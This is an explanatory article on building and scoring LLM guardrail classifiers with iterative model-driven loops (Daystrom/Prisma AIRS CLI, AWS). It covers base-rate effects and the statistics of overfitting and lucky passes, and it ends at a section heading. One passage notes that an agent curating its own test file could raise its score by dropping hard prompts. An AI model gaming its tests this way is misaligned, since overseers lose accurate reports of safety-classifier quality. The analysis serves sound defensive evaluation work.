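# Automated generation and testing of LLM guardrail classifiers by iterative refinement

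## Guardrail classifiers and the case for building them automatically

A guardrail classifier labels text entering or leaving an AI system as allowed or blocked. It is separate from the language model it protects, which answers the user. Language models also learn in training to refuse some requests, but a developer can change a guardrail without retraining the model, as Chua, Chan and Khoo note in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024). This makes guardrails convenient for rules that differ between products.

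Someone has to write those rules and check that the classifier follows them, and language models can now do much of this work. A model drafts a definition of what to block, writes test prompts, reviews the mistakes and revises the definition, repeating these steps until the score is high enough. This is quick and needs no user data. It is much less certain how well a score on model-written tests predicts how the guardrail will handle requests from real people.

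### Where a guardrail sits and what it blocks

An input guardrail checks the user's prompt before it reaches the protected model, and an output guardrail checks the response before it reaches the user. A system can use both, which helps because an innocent-looking question sometimes draws out a prohibited answer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for AI agents in settings such as banking and travel, has one guardrail for the user's turns and another for the agent's. According to *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), customers of the AWS guardrail service can turn checking on or off separately for prompts and responses. They can also have the service report a match without blocking anything.

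Some guardrails detect harmful content that nearly all developers would want to keep out of their products. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Even these categories depend somewhat on context. For example, the scheme classifies "I will kill you" as violence, though the sentence may be unobjectionable in a novel.

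Other rules make sense only for one application. AWS gives the example of a bank that might not want its chatbot to give investment advice. The question "Should I invest in gold?" harms nobody, and a broker's chatbot might exist to answer it. Chua and colleagues give the example of a healthcare policy chatbot that writes Python code on request. They call a prompt off-topic if it is irrelevant to the scope set in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so the same prompt can be on-topic in one product and off-topic in another. A vendor can ship a ready-made detector for threats of violence but can't know in advance what every customer's chatbot is for.

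The hard cases for such a rule are near-miss negatives, acceptable prompts that closely resemble prohibited ones. AWS's sample definition of investment advice covers inquiries about managing or allocating funds "with the goal of generating returns". Read literally, that includes a customer's question about which of the bank's own savings accounts pays the most interest. AWS tells customers not to put exceptions in a definition, so exempting the bank's products would go against its guidance. Whoever writes the definition has to find wording that separates the two kinds of question, then test whether it works.

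### Three forms of guardrail

In a hosted service, the developer supplies a short text and the vendor's classifier matches content against it. AWS allows a definition of 200 characters and up to five sample phrases. Prisma AIRS, a service from the security company Palo Alto Networks, allows 250 characters and five examples, with a limit of 1,000 characters for the name, description and examples together, according to the company's *Manage Applications, API Keys, Security Profiles, and Custom Topics*. The developer cannot change the underlying classifier, so can improve the guardrail only by improving the text.

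A second option is a language model that reads the definition at run time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models of this kind. Each takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can revise the policy at any time without retraining, and can read the reasoning to see where the policy went wrong. The drawback is the amount of compute required. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. To reduce this, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that the reasoning model should check.

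The remaining form is those smaller classifiers, which a developer fine-tunes, or trains further, on prompts already labelled as allowed or blocked. They are not given the policy and learn the boundary from the examples alone. They can run on very little computing power. One of the models that Chua and colleagues trained has 33 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and handled over 2,000 prompts a minute on a single graphics card. Small classifiers can also be more accurate, and OpenAI concedes that those trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

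A fine-tuned classifier usually outputs the probability of a violation, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it blocks a prompt. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable prompts. A language model used as a guardrail typically gives only a verdict. However, *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails adapted to a local linguistic context, recovers a probability from the likelihood the model assigns to the first token of its answer.

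The forms overlap in practice. Microsoft's *Custom categories* describes a hosted service that trains a new classifier for each customer. The service starts with a definition and at least 50 examples of what to catch, and a language model uses them to generate more training data.

### The cold-start problem

Fine-tuning a guardrail requires labelled prompts, and so does testing any type of guardrail. Before launch, a product has no users and therefore no real prompts to label, which is known as the cold-start problem.

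Examples of violations can remain scarce at first even after launch, because violations can be very rare. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At the 0.017% rate, a team reading prompts at random would have to read almost 600,000 to find a hundred examples. Public datasets were a poor substitute. Models trained on them did badly on OpenAI's traffic, where prompts were usually much longer than the posts and encyclopedia passages common in public data.

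OpenAI had GPT-3, its language model at the time, write the first examples. For self-harm, the team used a template that specified the type of self-harm, the narrator, when it happened, the kind of text and a required word, and filled the slots at random for variety. The team then labelled the results and trained a first classifier on them. Once real traffic was available, that classifier helped choose which prompts people should label next, favouring those it scored as likely violations and those it was least sure about, alongside a random sample. This method found up to 22 times more undesired content than random sampling alone.

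Language models have since become much better at writing such prompts, and Chua and colleagues trained a classifier on generated prompts alone. A developer can now generate thousands of customer questions about shares before a bank opens its chatbot to anyone, but can't tell from them whether real customers will ask in the same way.

### How to score a guardrail

Suppose the bank's developer tests a guardrail on 100 prompts, of which 20 ask for investment advice and 80 are acceptable. "Positive" means the guardrail blocks the prompt.

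| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (20) | 18 true positives | 2 false negatives |
| Acceptable (80) | 8 false positives | 72 true negatives |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of prohibited prompts that the guardrail blocks, here 18/20, or 90%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of acceptable prompts that it lets through, here 72/80, also 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable prompts that it blocks, here 10%. For automated loops, coverage means the smaller of TPR and TNR, so a guardrail can't score high by blocking everything or nothing.

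Precision is the share of blocks that are correct. The guardrail blocked 26 prompts and was right about 18 of them, which gives 69%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.69 × 0.90 / (0.69 + 0.90) ≈ 0.78

Macro F1 is the simple average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. With "allowed" as the class of interest, precision is 72/74 and recall is 72/80, so F1 is about 0.94 and macro F1 is about 0.86.

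Plain accuracy, the share of all prompts labelled correctly, does not have this property. The guardrail above is 90% accurate, but one that blocks nothing would still be 80% accurate on the same prompts, with a macro F1 of 0.44 and coverage of zero. Markov and colleagues had this problem when they audited their human labellers. Violations were so rare that agreement between labellers and auditors could look arbitrarily high, so the team switched to F1 on a sample chosen to include likely violations.

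The choice of test prompts also matters, because a classifier can do well on prompts it learned from, or that guided its design, without doing well on new ones. Developers therefore usually divide the labelled prompts into three sets. The classifier learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to compare versions and pick a threshold, and uses the held-out set only for the final measurement.

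A guardrail that consists of a written definition isn't trained in the ordinary sense, but it can still overfit. If the author reads the errors on a batch of prompts and rewords the definition to fix them, that batch has become training data, and the score on it will tend to overstate how well the new wording works. A held-out set corrects for this, but not for prompts that are all unlike real traffic, which can easily happen when one model generated every set.

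### Why rare violations change the picture

A guardrail with a TPR and TNR of 90% can still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks when prohibited requests are rare. Suppose it handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is prohibited. It correctly blocks 900 of the 1,000 violations, but it also blocks 10% of the 999,000 acceptable requests, or 99,900. Under 1% of its 100,800 blocks are correct.

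Nothing about the classifier has changed since the test. If π is the share of requests that are prohibited (the base rate), then

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + (1 − TNR) × (1 − π))

and a small π lets false positives swamp the total. The table below keeps TPR at 90% and varies the rest, per million requests.

| Share prohibited | TNR | Violations blocked | Acceptable requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
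|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% |
| 8% | 90% | 72,000 | 92,000 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

The top row shows what a developer would see on a test set with equal numbers of prohibited and acceptable prompts, a common design for generated data. The 8% row uses the share of malicious queries reported in earlier research on real deployments and cited by *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models. Particular categories can be far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. By contrast, the bank's customers may well ask about investments more often than 1 time in 1,000, but the developer doesn't know the rate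 before launch.

The bottom row roughly matches Palo Alto Networks' stated target of at most 0.1% incorrect blocks and up to 10% incorrect allows, if those are shares of acceptable and prohibited requests respectively. Slightly more than half of the blocks would still be mistakes. But only 1 in 1,000 acceptable requests would be wrongly blocked, compared with 1 in 10 at a TNR of 90%, and this rate probably matters more to users. *TWGuard* reports from field experience that false positives can substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs.

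Computer security faced the same base-rate problem long before chatbots. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that detecting intrusions requires a very low false alarm rate as well as a high TPR. The problem has persisted. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Almost half of the alerts were near-miss negatives, correct matches on activity that turned out to have a legitimate business explanation.

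### OpenAI's human-led loop of 2023

Automated refinement has a direct predecessor in which people did most of the thinking. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), a post from August of that year, sets out a procedure for improving a written content policy:

1. Policy experts write a guideline, pick a small number of examples and label them according to the guideline. OpenAI calls this the golden set.
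2. GPT-4, then the company's leading model, reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts examine the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, and clarify the guideline where it was ambiguous.

They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they are satisfied with the policy. GPT-4 can then apply the policy directly, or its labels can be used to fine-tune a much smaller model that handles large volumes better.

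In this procedure, a disagreement between the model and a human reviewer may be evidence of a problem with the policy as well as with the model. Search Engine Journal reproduced an example from the post in which a human reviewer labeled a piece of content K3, the category for promoting non-violent harm, while GPT-4 labeled it as no violation. Asking the model to explain its label helped the reviewer see where the guideline was unclear.

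OpenAI said this cut policy development from months to hours. The company found that the method's labels were worse than those of experienced moderators but better than those of lightly trained ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. OpenAI's post gives no numerical stopping rule and no held-out set for a final check after the experts have revised the policy against the golden set. Still, the golden set contained the experts' own judgments, so a rising score meant that the model agreed more with people who understood the policy's purpose.

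Later systems gave most of the experts' steps to a model. Prisma AIRS CLI's *Guardrail Generation* documents a loop that starts with a person stating what the guardrail should block or allow. A model then drafts the definition, synthetic prompts test it, and the model analyses the failures and revises the text until coverage reaches a target, by default the same 90% as in the example above. The labelling can be automated too. When a developer asks a model for an off-topic prompt, as Chua and colleagues did, the prompt that comes back is labelled off-topic whether or not it is. Markov and colleagues had tried labelling generated text this way in 2022 and found that adding a large amount of it made their classifier worse. They suspected noise in the data, though they already had a large set of carefully labelled examples, which a developer does not have before launch.

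## Two published loops, step by step

Daystrom is an open-source command-line tool that drafts, tests and revises guardrail definitions for Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' hosted service. Its maintainer later renamed it the Prisma AIRS CLI and replaced its original loop. AWS has published a simpler loop for its own guardrail service. In each case a language model rewrites the definition while the vendor's classifier stays the same. The loops differ mainly in who writes the tests, whether the tests change between iterations, and when the process ends.

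The Daystrom repository belongs to the GitHub account cdot65. Its front page gives no personal name and doesn't present the tool as an official product. The renamed version is also published under cdot65 on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, according to Pkg Stats' *Prisma AIRS CLI*. Palo Alto Networks has its own GitHub account and offers best-effort support for what it posts there, according to its *prismacloud-cli* page. Daystrom therefore looks like an independent project, and its maintainer's statements about Prisma AIRS are a user's observations, not the vendor's specification.

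The tool's documentation describes how the loop works but is weak evidence of its effectiveness. Version 1.0.0 of the renamed tool had 537 automated tests, according to Prisma AIRS CLI's *Release Notes*, but these use simulated services and never contact the real one, so they cannot show whether a finished guardrail blocks the right prompts.

### One iteration in order

A run begins with a short instruction from a person, such as "Block discussions about building explosives", and a choice of intent. A block topic describes prompts that the application should refuse, and an allow topic describes prompts that it should accept. Daystrom's *Core Loop* gives the sequence that follows:

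1. A language model drafts a topic, which consists of a name, a description and two to five example prompts.
2. The tool trims the draft to the service's length limits.
3. The tool creates the topic on the live service, attaches it to the application's security profile and waits ten seconds for the change to take effect.
4. The model writes test prompts. Some should match the topic and others are near-miss negatives. It gives each one an expected result and a category, such as "direct-request".
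5. The tool sends the prompts to the service and records the verdicts.
6. The tool calculates TPR, TNR and coverage.
7. The model looks for patterns in the errors and suggests changes.
8. If coverage is below the target, the model revises the description and examples, and the sequence restarts at step 2.

The tool trims drafts because models routinely exceed the 250-character limit on descriptions even when prompted not to, according to Daystrom's *Design Decisions*. The tool could reject a long draft and ask for another, but trimming avoids another model call and always produces something the service will accept. If the description and examples together are too long, the tool first drops examples from the end of the list, and shortens the description only if that isn't enough. It cuts without regard to meaning, and the Prisma AIRS CLI documentation warns that this can remove the part of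 a description that defines the topic and leave only the exceptions.

At step 7 the model receives the definition, all the test results and the metrics. cdot65's *Metrics & Evaluation* gives the example of a weapons guardrail that blocks a cooking discussion because the guardrail's examples included the word "knife". The model might suggest narrowing the description to exclude kitchens. If violations got through in coded language, it might suggest adding a euphemistic example. The maintainer considers near-miss negatives like the cooking discussion the hardest cases and the ones that lead to the most improvement.

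According to Daystrom's *Architecture Overview*, one model does all the drafting, test writing and analysis, by default Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. No person checks the labels on the test prompts, so the score measures how closely the service's classifier agrees with the model's interpretation of the original instruction. Measuring this agreement is useful because the classifier is a separate system and may well interpret a short description differently. But if the model misinterprets a bank's instruction as blocking questions about the bank's own savings accounts, it can write that mistake into both the definition and the tests. The loop can then reach 90% coverage while enforcing the wrong rule. In OpenAI's 2023 procedure, the experts' own labels would have exposed this mistake.

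### The locked name and the memory

The model picks the topic's name in the first iteration and can't change it later. Prisma AIRS identifies topics by name, so a new name would create a second topic and leave security profiles referring to the first. If the model returns a different name with a revision, the tool restores the original.

Daystrom also keeps a memory between runs. When a run ends, the model reads the run's history and writes down lessons, such as how many example prompts worked best. (The maintainer thinks the description matters most to the service's matching, and that a few specific examples often do better than many broad ones.) The tool files the lessons under the topic's keywords and reuses them for any later topic that shares at least half of those keywords. For example, it can use lessons from a run on "api-injection-sql" in a later run on "injection-prompt-sql".

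Lessons take up at most 3,000 characters of the model's prompt by default. The lessons confirmed by the most runs go in first and in full, followed by shortened versions of others until the space runs out. The loop has tested even the most confirmed lessons, which the maintainer calls "battle-tested", only on prompts it generated itself. If the model habitually overlooks some way of asking a question, more runs may not correct this.

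### Block and allow topics

Daystrom specifies whether the model is revising a block topic or an allow topic, because the more serious error differs. For a block topic, the priority is reducing false negatives, which are dangerous prompts that get through, so the model broadens the description and examples. For an allow topic, the priority is reducing false positives, so the model narrows the description. According to the maintainer, without this instruction the model treats every topic as a block topic and broadens it, which makes allow topics worse.

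The documentation is confusing about what counts as a false positive on an allow topic. *Design Decisions* describes it as a legitimate conversation that the guardrail blocks. But for allow topics the tool records a detection when the service classifies a prompt as permitted, so a false positive should be a prompt outside the permitted topic that the guardrail lets through. A narrower description would reduce these errors but would tend to block more legitimate conversations. The confusion doesn't affect coverage, which is the smaller of the two rates whichever class counts as positive.

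The test prompts also differ by intent. For allow topics, the model writes about 15 on-topic prompts and about 25 off-topic ones, according to Daystrom's *Release Notes*.

Allow topics did not work in early versions. Prisma AIRS never sets its "triggered" flag for an allow topic, but the tool relied on that flag, so every allow topic had a TPR of 0%. Version 1.1.0 switched to another field, but that field had the same value for every prompt. Version 1.1.1 corrected the mistake and also fixed a default setting that had left all topic guardrails unenforced. The loop could not have identified these faults from a low score. Its only response to failure is to revise the definition, so it would have kept rewriting definitions that might have been good.

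### What later iterations test, and when they stop

In early versions the model wrote a new set of test prompts for every iteration. A revision could then break something that had worked before without anyone noticing, because the relevant prompt was no longer in the test. An option in version 1.1.0 let users keep old prompts, and version 1.4.0 made a mixture standard. From the second iteration onwards, each suite contains:

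- carried failures, the prompts that the guardrail got wrong in the previous iteration, to see whether the revision fixed them
- regression tests, the prompts that it got right, to see whether the revision broke them
- fresh prompts, with more of them in the categories that had the highest error rates.

For example, if 40% of indirect requests got through but only 5% of direct ones did, the model writes more indirect requests. The tool removes duplicates only when their text is identical, ignoring capitalization, so a slightly reworded prompt still counts as new.

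The classifier got each prompt in a suite either right or wrong, so the carried failures and regression tests together should include all of the previous suite. If the model writes 40 new prompts each time and nothing limits the total, new prompts make up half of the second suite but only a tenth of the tenth. A growing share of the score would then come from prompts whose results the model had already seen.

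By default the loop stops when coverage reaches 90% or after 20 iterations, whichever comes first. The release notes for the renamed tool also list "plateau detection", presumably a check for whether scores have stopped rising, but don't explain it. If the loop runs out of iterations before reaching 90%, it returns the version with the highest coverage. Since the test suite changes each iteration, that version may have had an easier test. Picking the best of many noisy scores is a separate statistical problem.

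The following run is invented. A developer asks for a guardrail to block help with weapons manufacturing. The model drafts the description "Making weapons such as guns and knives", with "How do I make a knife?" among the examples, then writes 20 prohibited and 20 acceptable prompts. The guardrail blocks 16 of the prohibited prompts and lets through 14 of the acceptable ones, for a TPR of 80%, a TNR of 70% and coverage of 70%. The four prohibited prompts it misses present the request as fiction, as in "In my novel a machinist makes a pistol. List his steps." The six acceptable prompts it blocks include "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" and a history student's question about rifle factories.

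The model drops the knife example, adds one about a novel and changes the description to "Instructions for making a working weapon, including in stories". The second suite contains the 10 prompts that the guardrail misclassified, the 30 it classified correctly and 20 new ones.

| Invented second iteration | Prohibited prompts blocked | Acceptable prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Carried failures | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
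| Regression tests | 16 of 16 | 13 of 14 |
| Fresh prompts | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 27 of 30 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

Coverage is now 90%, so the loop stops. On the fresh prompts alone it is only 80%, because 2 of the 10 new violations got through. The new wording also makes the guardrail block a question it previously allowed, about a film in which a character builds a crossbow. The loop reports this regression, but the stopping rule depends only on coverage.

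The 80% isn't a reliable estimate of performance on real traffic either. It comes from very few prompts, and the model concentrated them in the categories that had given the most trouble.

### Limits that the maintainer reports

On the real service, a custom topic about weapons would probably never get that far. The Prisma AIRS CLI documentation warns that weapons, explosives and some other sensitive subjects trigger built-in safety layers that override the custom topic. The guardrail then blocks every prompt, including unrelated ones, so the TPR is 100% and the TNR is 0%. Coverage is therefore zero in every iteration, and changes to the description, exclusions or examples have no visible effect.

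The maintainer suspects that the built-in layers respond to the topic's name or subject area. If they respond to the name, the loop can't revise the cause of the problem, because the name is locked. The maintainer advises relying on the service's standard protections for these subjects instead of creating custom block topics. However, the tool's own sample commands create such topics. The Prisma AIRS CLI guide that contains this warning uses weapons manufacturing, and the front page of the original Daystrom repository uses explosives.

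Allow topics typically reach only 40–70% coverage, depending on how broad the topic is. At 70%, the guardrail misclassifies 30% of the test prompts in one of the two classes, so it either blocks many permitted prompts or lets through many that it should block. Most allow topics would run for all 20 iterations without reaching the default target of 90%.

According to the maintainer, the service matches allow topics by broad similarity of meaning and doesn't apply logical conditions, so exclusions such as "not X" fail and often increase false positives. For example, if a tutoring company describes an allow topic as "maths homework, not physics", the mention of physics may make the description more similar to a physics question, so the guardrail becomes more likely to let one through.

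According to the same documentation, descriptions under 100 characters consistently did better than longer, more specific ones. This complicates a loop that learns from its errors, because the obvious way to fix an error in a definition is to add a qualification. The maintainer's example of a useful suggestion does this by narrowing a description to exclude kitchens. That example concerns a block topic and the warning concerns allow topics, but AWS also advises customers against writing exceptions into a definition.

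The best results usually come in the first few iterations, and extended refinement often lowers coverage. The definition may get worse as it accumulates qualifications. Or the tests may get harder because the new prompts concentrate on cases the guardrail handled poorly, so coverage could fall even if the definition were no worse. Running the early and late definitions on the same held-out set would distinguish these explanations, but the maintainer reports no such comparison.

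The documentation gives no data for these limits. It omits the number of topics and runs the maintainer tried, the test prompts, and the scores by iteration. Because the statements are unfavourable to the maintainer's own tool, they are more credible than a claim of success from the same source would be. Still, 40–70% is only a rough range from one project's experience with synthetic prompts.

### The redesign with a fixed test file

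Version 2.0.0 removed the built-in loop and its memory. By April 2026 the documentation described a new arrangement, in which an external AI agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI does the drafting and analysis and the tool only carries out commands. Prisma AIRS CLI's *CLI Commands* lists the four that matter here:

- `create` writes a topic, or overwrites an existing one with the same name.
- `apply` attaches the topic to a security profile.
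- `eval` runs a file of labelled prompts through the service and calculates the metrics.
- `revert` removes the topic from the profile and deletes it.

The agent follows a written protocol, which Prisma AIRS CLI's *Guardrail Optimization* summarises. It first tests the unmodified profile to get a baseline. Then it creates or edits the topic, applies it and runs the test file. It keeps the change if the metrics improve and reverts if they get worse. It repeats this until someone interrupts it. Since `revert` deletes the topic without restoring the earlier wording, the agent has to keep its own record of the last good version and recreate the topic from that.

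The maintainer chose a fixed file because it makes results reproducible, according to Prisma AIRS CLI's *Design Decisions*. A fixed file also avoids comparing scores from different tests. If coverage rises from 70% to 80% on the same prompts, the new definition handled those prompts better.

People can also supply the labels themselves. The file is a table with columns for the prompt, whether it belongs to the topic, and whether the topic is to be blocked or allowed. A bank's compliance officer could fill it in using a spreadsheet, and after launch a developer could add prompts from real customers. A good score on that file would be much better evidence than a good score on prompts from the model that wrote the definition.

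But the tool does not require the prompts to come from people. *Design Decisions* envisages that the agent can "curate and evolve the prompt set over time". An agent that edits its own test could raise its score by removing difficult prompts or adding easy ones, and the summarised protocol does not prevent this.

The agent can still overfit to a file that nobody edits, because it can test any number of wordings against the file and sees every misclassified prompt after each test. Some of the improvement may then come from phrases that happen to suit those particular prompts. The original loop tested each revision on some fresh prompts, but the redesign has no fresh prompts and no held-out set for a final check. A developer could add a held-out set fairly easily by keeping a second file away from the agent and running `eval` on it once at the end.

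The tool's audit command could also help. It has a language model write new test prompts, by default up to 20 for each topic in a security profile. These prompts are synthetic, but the agent has not already tuned the definition to them. The command also looks for conflicts between topics, where a prompt gets past one topic and wrongly triggers another.

The other feature is a connection to the red-teaming module in Prisma AIRS, which attacks an application to find its weaknesses. The module can draw on a library of known attacks or use an adversarial agent that keeps trying over several turns of conversation. Daystrom's *Red Team Scanning* calls this a "second layer of validation" beyond the loop's synthetic tests. However, the worked example in Prisma AIRS CLI's *Guardrail Generation to Red Team Scan* reuses the guardrail's evaluation prompts as the red-team attack. This tests the whole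 application, not only the guardrail, but it can't uncover kinds of requests missing from the original prompts.

### AWS's test-driven method

Patel's *Automate building guardrails for Amazon Bedrock using test-driven development* presents AWS's method as a manual procedure with an optional automated version. The method is named after test-driven development, the practice of writing a program's tests before the program itself, but the worked example creates the guardrail before the tests.

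The example is a company that tutors pupils in mathematics online, only in grades 6–12. Its guardrail has three denied topics, namely in-person tutoring, other subjects and other age groups. It also has filters for harmful content and personal information, and a list of forbidden words and phrases. A person prepares a file of test cases, each labelled with whether the guardrail should intervene. A script runs them through the guardrail without calling the protected model, then marks each one as passed or failed. The person reads the failures and can change any part of the guardrail.

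In the automated version, the user supplies a name, a description and the number of iterations. A language model writes the denied topics from the description, then writes 30 test cases from the same information. Twenty of the cases test user prompts and ten test responses, which Daystrom's loop does not cover. AWS then has the script repeat these steps:

1. Fetch the current guardrail and save it as a numbered version.
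2. Run all 30 test cases.
3. Give the results to the model, which rewrites the denied topics.
4. Update the guardrail with the new topics.

The model can change only the denied topics, so it can't correct an error that comes from another part of the guardrail. For example, the tutoring company's word list includes "college" and "university". If a grade 12 pupil made a legitimate request for help with algebra "before I start college", the word filter would presumably block it however well the model rewrote the topics. A person following the manual procedure could see the cause and remove the word.

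The loop has no target score and stops after the number of iterations the user chose. It saves a numbered version and a results file for each iteration, and the user decides which version to keep. In each iteration, the model rewrites the topics after the tests, so the loop never tests the final rewrite. A user who wants the newest version has to run the tests once more.

| | Daystrom, original loop | Prisma AIRS CLI, redesigned | AWS, automated version |
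|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | The model that writes the definition | Whoever prepares the file, possibly the agent | A model working from the same description as the guardrail |
| Tests in later iterations | Earlier prompts plus fresh ones | The same file, unless someone edits it | The same 30 cases |
| What the model can revise | Description and examples | Description and examples | Denied topics |
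| When it stops | At 90% coverage or after 20 iterations | When someone interrupts it | After a number of iterations set by the user |
| Which version it keeps | The one with the highest coverage | The last one that improved the metrics | All of them |

AWS recommends reviewing the automated version's results after every iteration, warns that the guardrail may still fail some tests, and suggests using the automated steps mainly to learn how to modify a guardrail. It gives no pass rates from before and after refinement. It used Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are several generations old. Newer models might write better topics and tests, but the tests would still check the guardrail against the model's own interpretation of a short description.

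AWS has since given people a larger role in refining another part of the same service. Its Automated Reasoning checks translate a written policy into formal logic and use it to look for factual errors in a model's answers, rather than to classify prohibited topics. The customer supplies a document from which the policy is created, and *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a feature that writes test questions from the same document. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced automated revision in June 2026. The system diagnoses failed tests and proposes corrections, but the customer must approve each one before it takes effect, according to *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*. A similar approval step could stop a guardrail loop from adopting a rule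 the developer never wanted, provided the developer reads the changes closely enough to notice. It would not reveal what the tests had left out. When the policy and the test questions come from the same document, both are likely to omit situations that the document doesn't mention.

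## What theory says about stopping and repeated testing

A refinement loop can reach its target without improving the guardrail, either because it fixed only the prompts it had already seen or because it ran so many tests that one score came out high by luck. Both effects are simple to calculate if the test prompts are independent draws from one population and their labels are correct. Model-written prompts often meet neither condition, which usually makes a score less reliable than calculated.

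### Passing on old prompts

In the invented weapons run, the loop stopped at 90% coverage although the guardrail scored only 80% on fresh prompts. This can happen even if the revision brings no general improvement. Suppose a guardrail gets 16 of 20 prompts right in each class, and the revision fixes only the eight failures. The second test contains the original 40 prompts, all now correct, and 20 fresh prompts per class, of which the guardrail again gets 16 right. It now gets 36 of 40 right in each class, so coverage is 90% and a loop with Daystrom's default target stops.

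The gap widens with more iterations. Let p be the share of fresh prompts that the guardrail gets right. If each iteration adds the same number of fresh prompts, and every revision fixes all known failures without breaking anything, the score in iteration t is

score = 1 − (1 − p) / t

With p at 80%, the scores are 80%, 90%, 93% and so on. With p at 50%, no better than a coin toss, the guardrail still reaches 90% in the fifth iteration.

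Real loops are seldom this extreme. A fix often helps with similar fresh prompts too, and it may break some old ones. A Prisma AIRS definition has room for only five examples, so it can't store eight failures word for word, though a fine-tuned classifier with millions of parameters could memorise them all. The developer can avoid the problem by calculating coverage on the fresh prompts alone. In the example, that score would have been 80%, and the loop would have continued. But a sample of only 20 prompts per class can produce a high score by chance.

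### Passing by luck

Now suppose that every iteration uses only fresh prompts, 20 per class, and that the guardrail never improves. Its true TPR and TNR are both 80%. To score 90% coverage it has to get at least 18 of 20 right in both classes. For one class, the binomial distribution gives

P(18 or more of 20) = 190 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁰
= 0.1369 + 0.0576 + 0.0115 ≈ 0.206

The chance of this in both classes is 0.206², or about 4.2%. Over 20 independent iterations, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.042)²⁰, or about 58%. A loop limited to 20 iterations would therefore approve this guardrail more often than not, even though no revision had improved it.

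The table repeats the calculation for better guardrails and for tests with 200 prompts per class, where 90% means 180 correct.

| True TPR and TNR | 20 per class, one test | 20 per class, at least once in 20 tests | 200 per class, one test | 200 per class, at least once in 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.2% | 58% | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 4.5 million |
| 85% | 16% | 97% | 0.06% | 1.3% |
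| 90% | 46% | over 99.9% | 31% | 99.9% |

Larger tests almost eliminate lucky passes for guardrails well below the target, but reduce them much less for guardrails just below it. A guardrail with true rates of 88% still has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts with 200 prompts per class. The last row shows the opposite error, where a guardrail that exactly meets the target fails a single test more often than it passes because both classes have to reach 90% in the same test.

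If no version reaches the target, a loop can keep the one with the highest coverage, as cdot65's does. That highest score is biased upwards, because each score is a true rate plus noise, and choosing the maximum tends to pick versions whose noise was positive. For the earlier guardrail with true rates of 80%, coverage on 20 prompts per class averages 75% in a single test, which is below 80% because coverage is the smaller of two noisy rates. The best of 20 such tests averages 88%. With 200 prompts per class, the two averages are about 78% and 83%, so the bias shrinks but doesn't disappear.

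Keeping the highest-scoring version is still reasonable, since a better version is more likely to score well, but it is a mistake to report its winning score as an estimate of future performance. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that when researchers repeatedly use a test set and choose the model with the lowest error, that error understates the true error, "sometimes substantially". Testing the chosen version on new prompts removes this bias.

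### How much one score can show

Even a single, properly run test leaves a lot of uncertainty when it is small. If a guardrail blocks 18 of 20 prohibited prompts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from about 68% to 99%, so it could plausibly miss anywhere from almost none to almost a third of violations.

The common shortcut, based on the normal distribution, gives an interval of 77% to 103%. The upper limit is impossible because it is above 100%, and the lower limit is too optimistic. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this shortcut for small evaluations of language models and recommends exact or Bayesian intervals instead. It found that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also perform poorly. The paper also notes that questions in such evaluations are often correlated. For example, twenty rewordings of one request for share tips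 may contain little more information than a single request, and an exact interval doesn't correct for this.

A developer who wants to claim a TPR of at least 90% can calculate how many test prompts the claim requires. A guardrail with a true rate of exactly 90% gets n prompts right in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 prompts and 4.7% for 29, so 29 prompts without a miss are enough to support the claim with 95% one-sided confidence. With one miss, the developer needs 46 prompts in total, and with two misses, 61.

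For a claim about coverage, the guardrail has to pass this test in both classes. The confidence is still 95% without further correction, because if true coverage is below 90%, at least one of the two rates is too, and the guardrail has less than a 5% chance of passing in that class.

However, the minimum test is hard to pass. A guardrail with true rates of 95% would get all 58 prompts right only about 5% of the time. With 200 prompts per class, it would need 188 correct in each and would pass about 63% of the time. Larger tests therefore reject fewer good guardrails, as well as catching bad ones.

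### Reusing a held-out set

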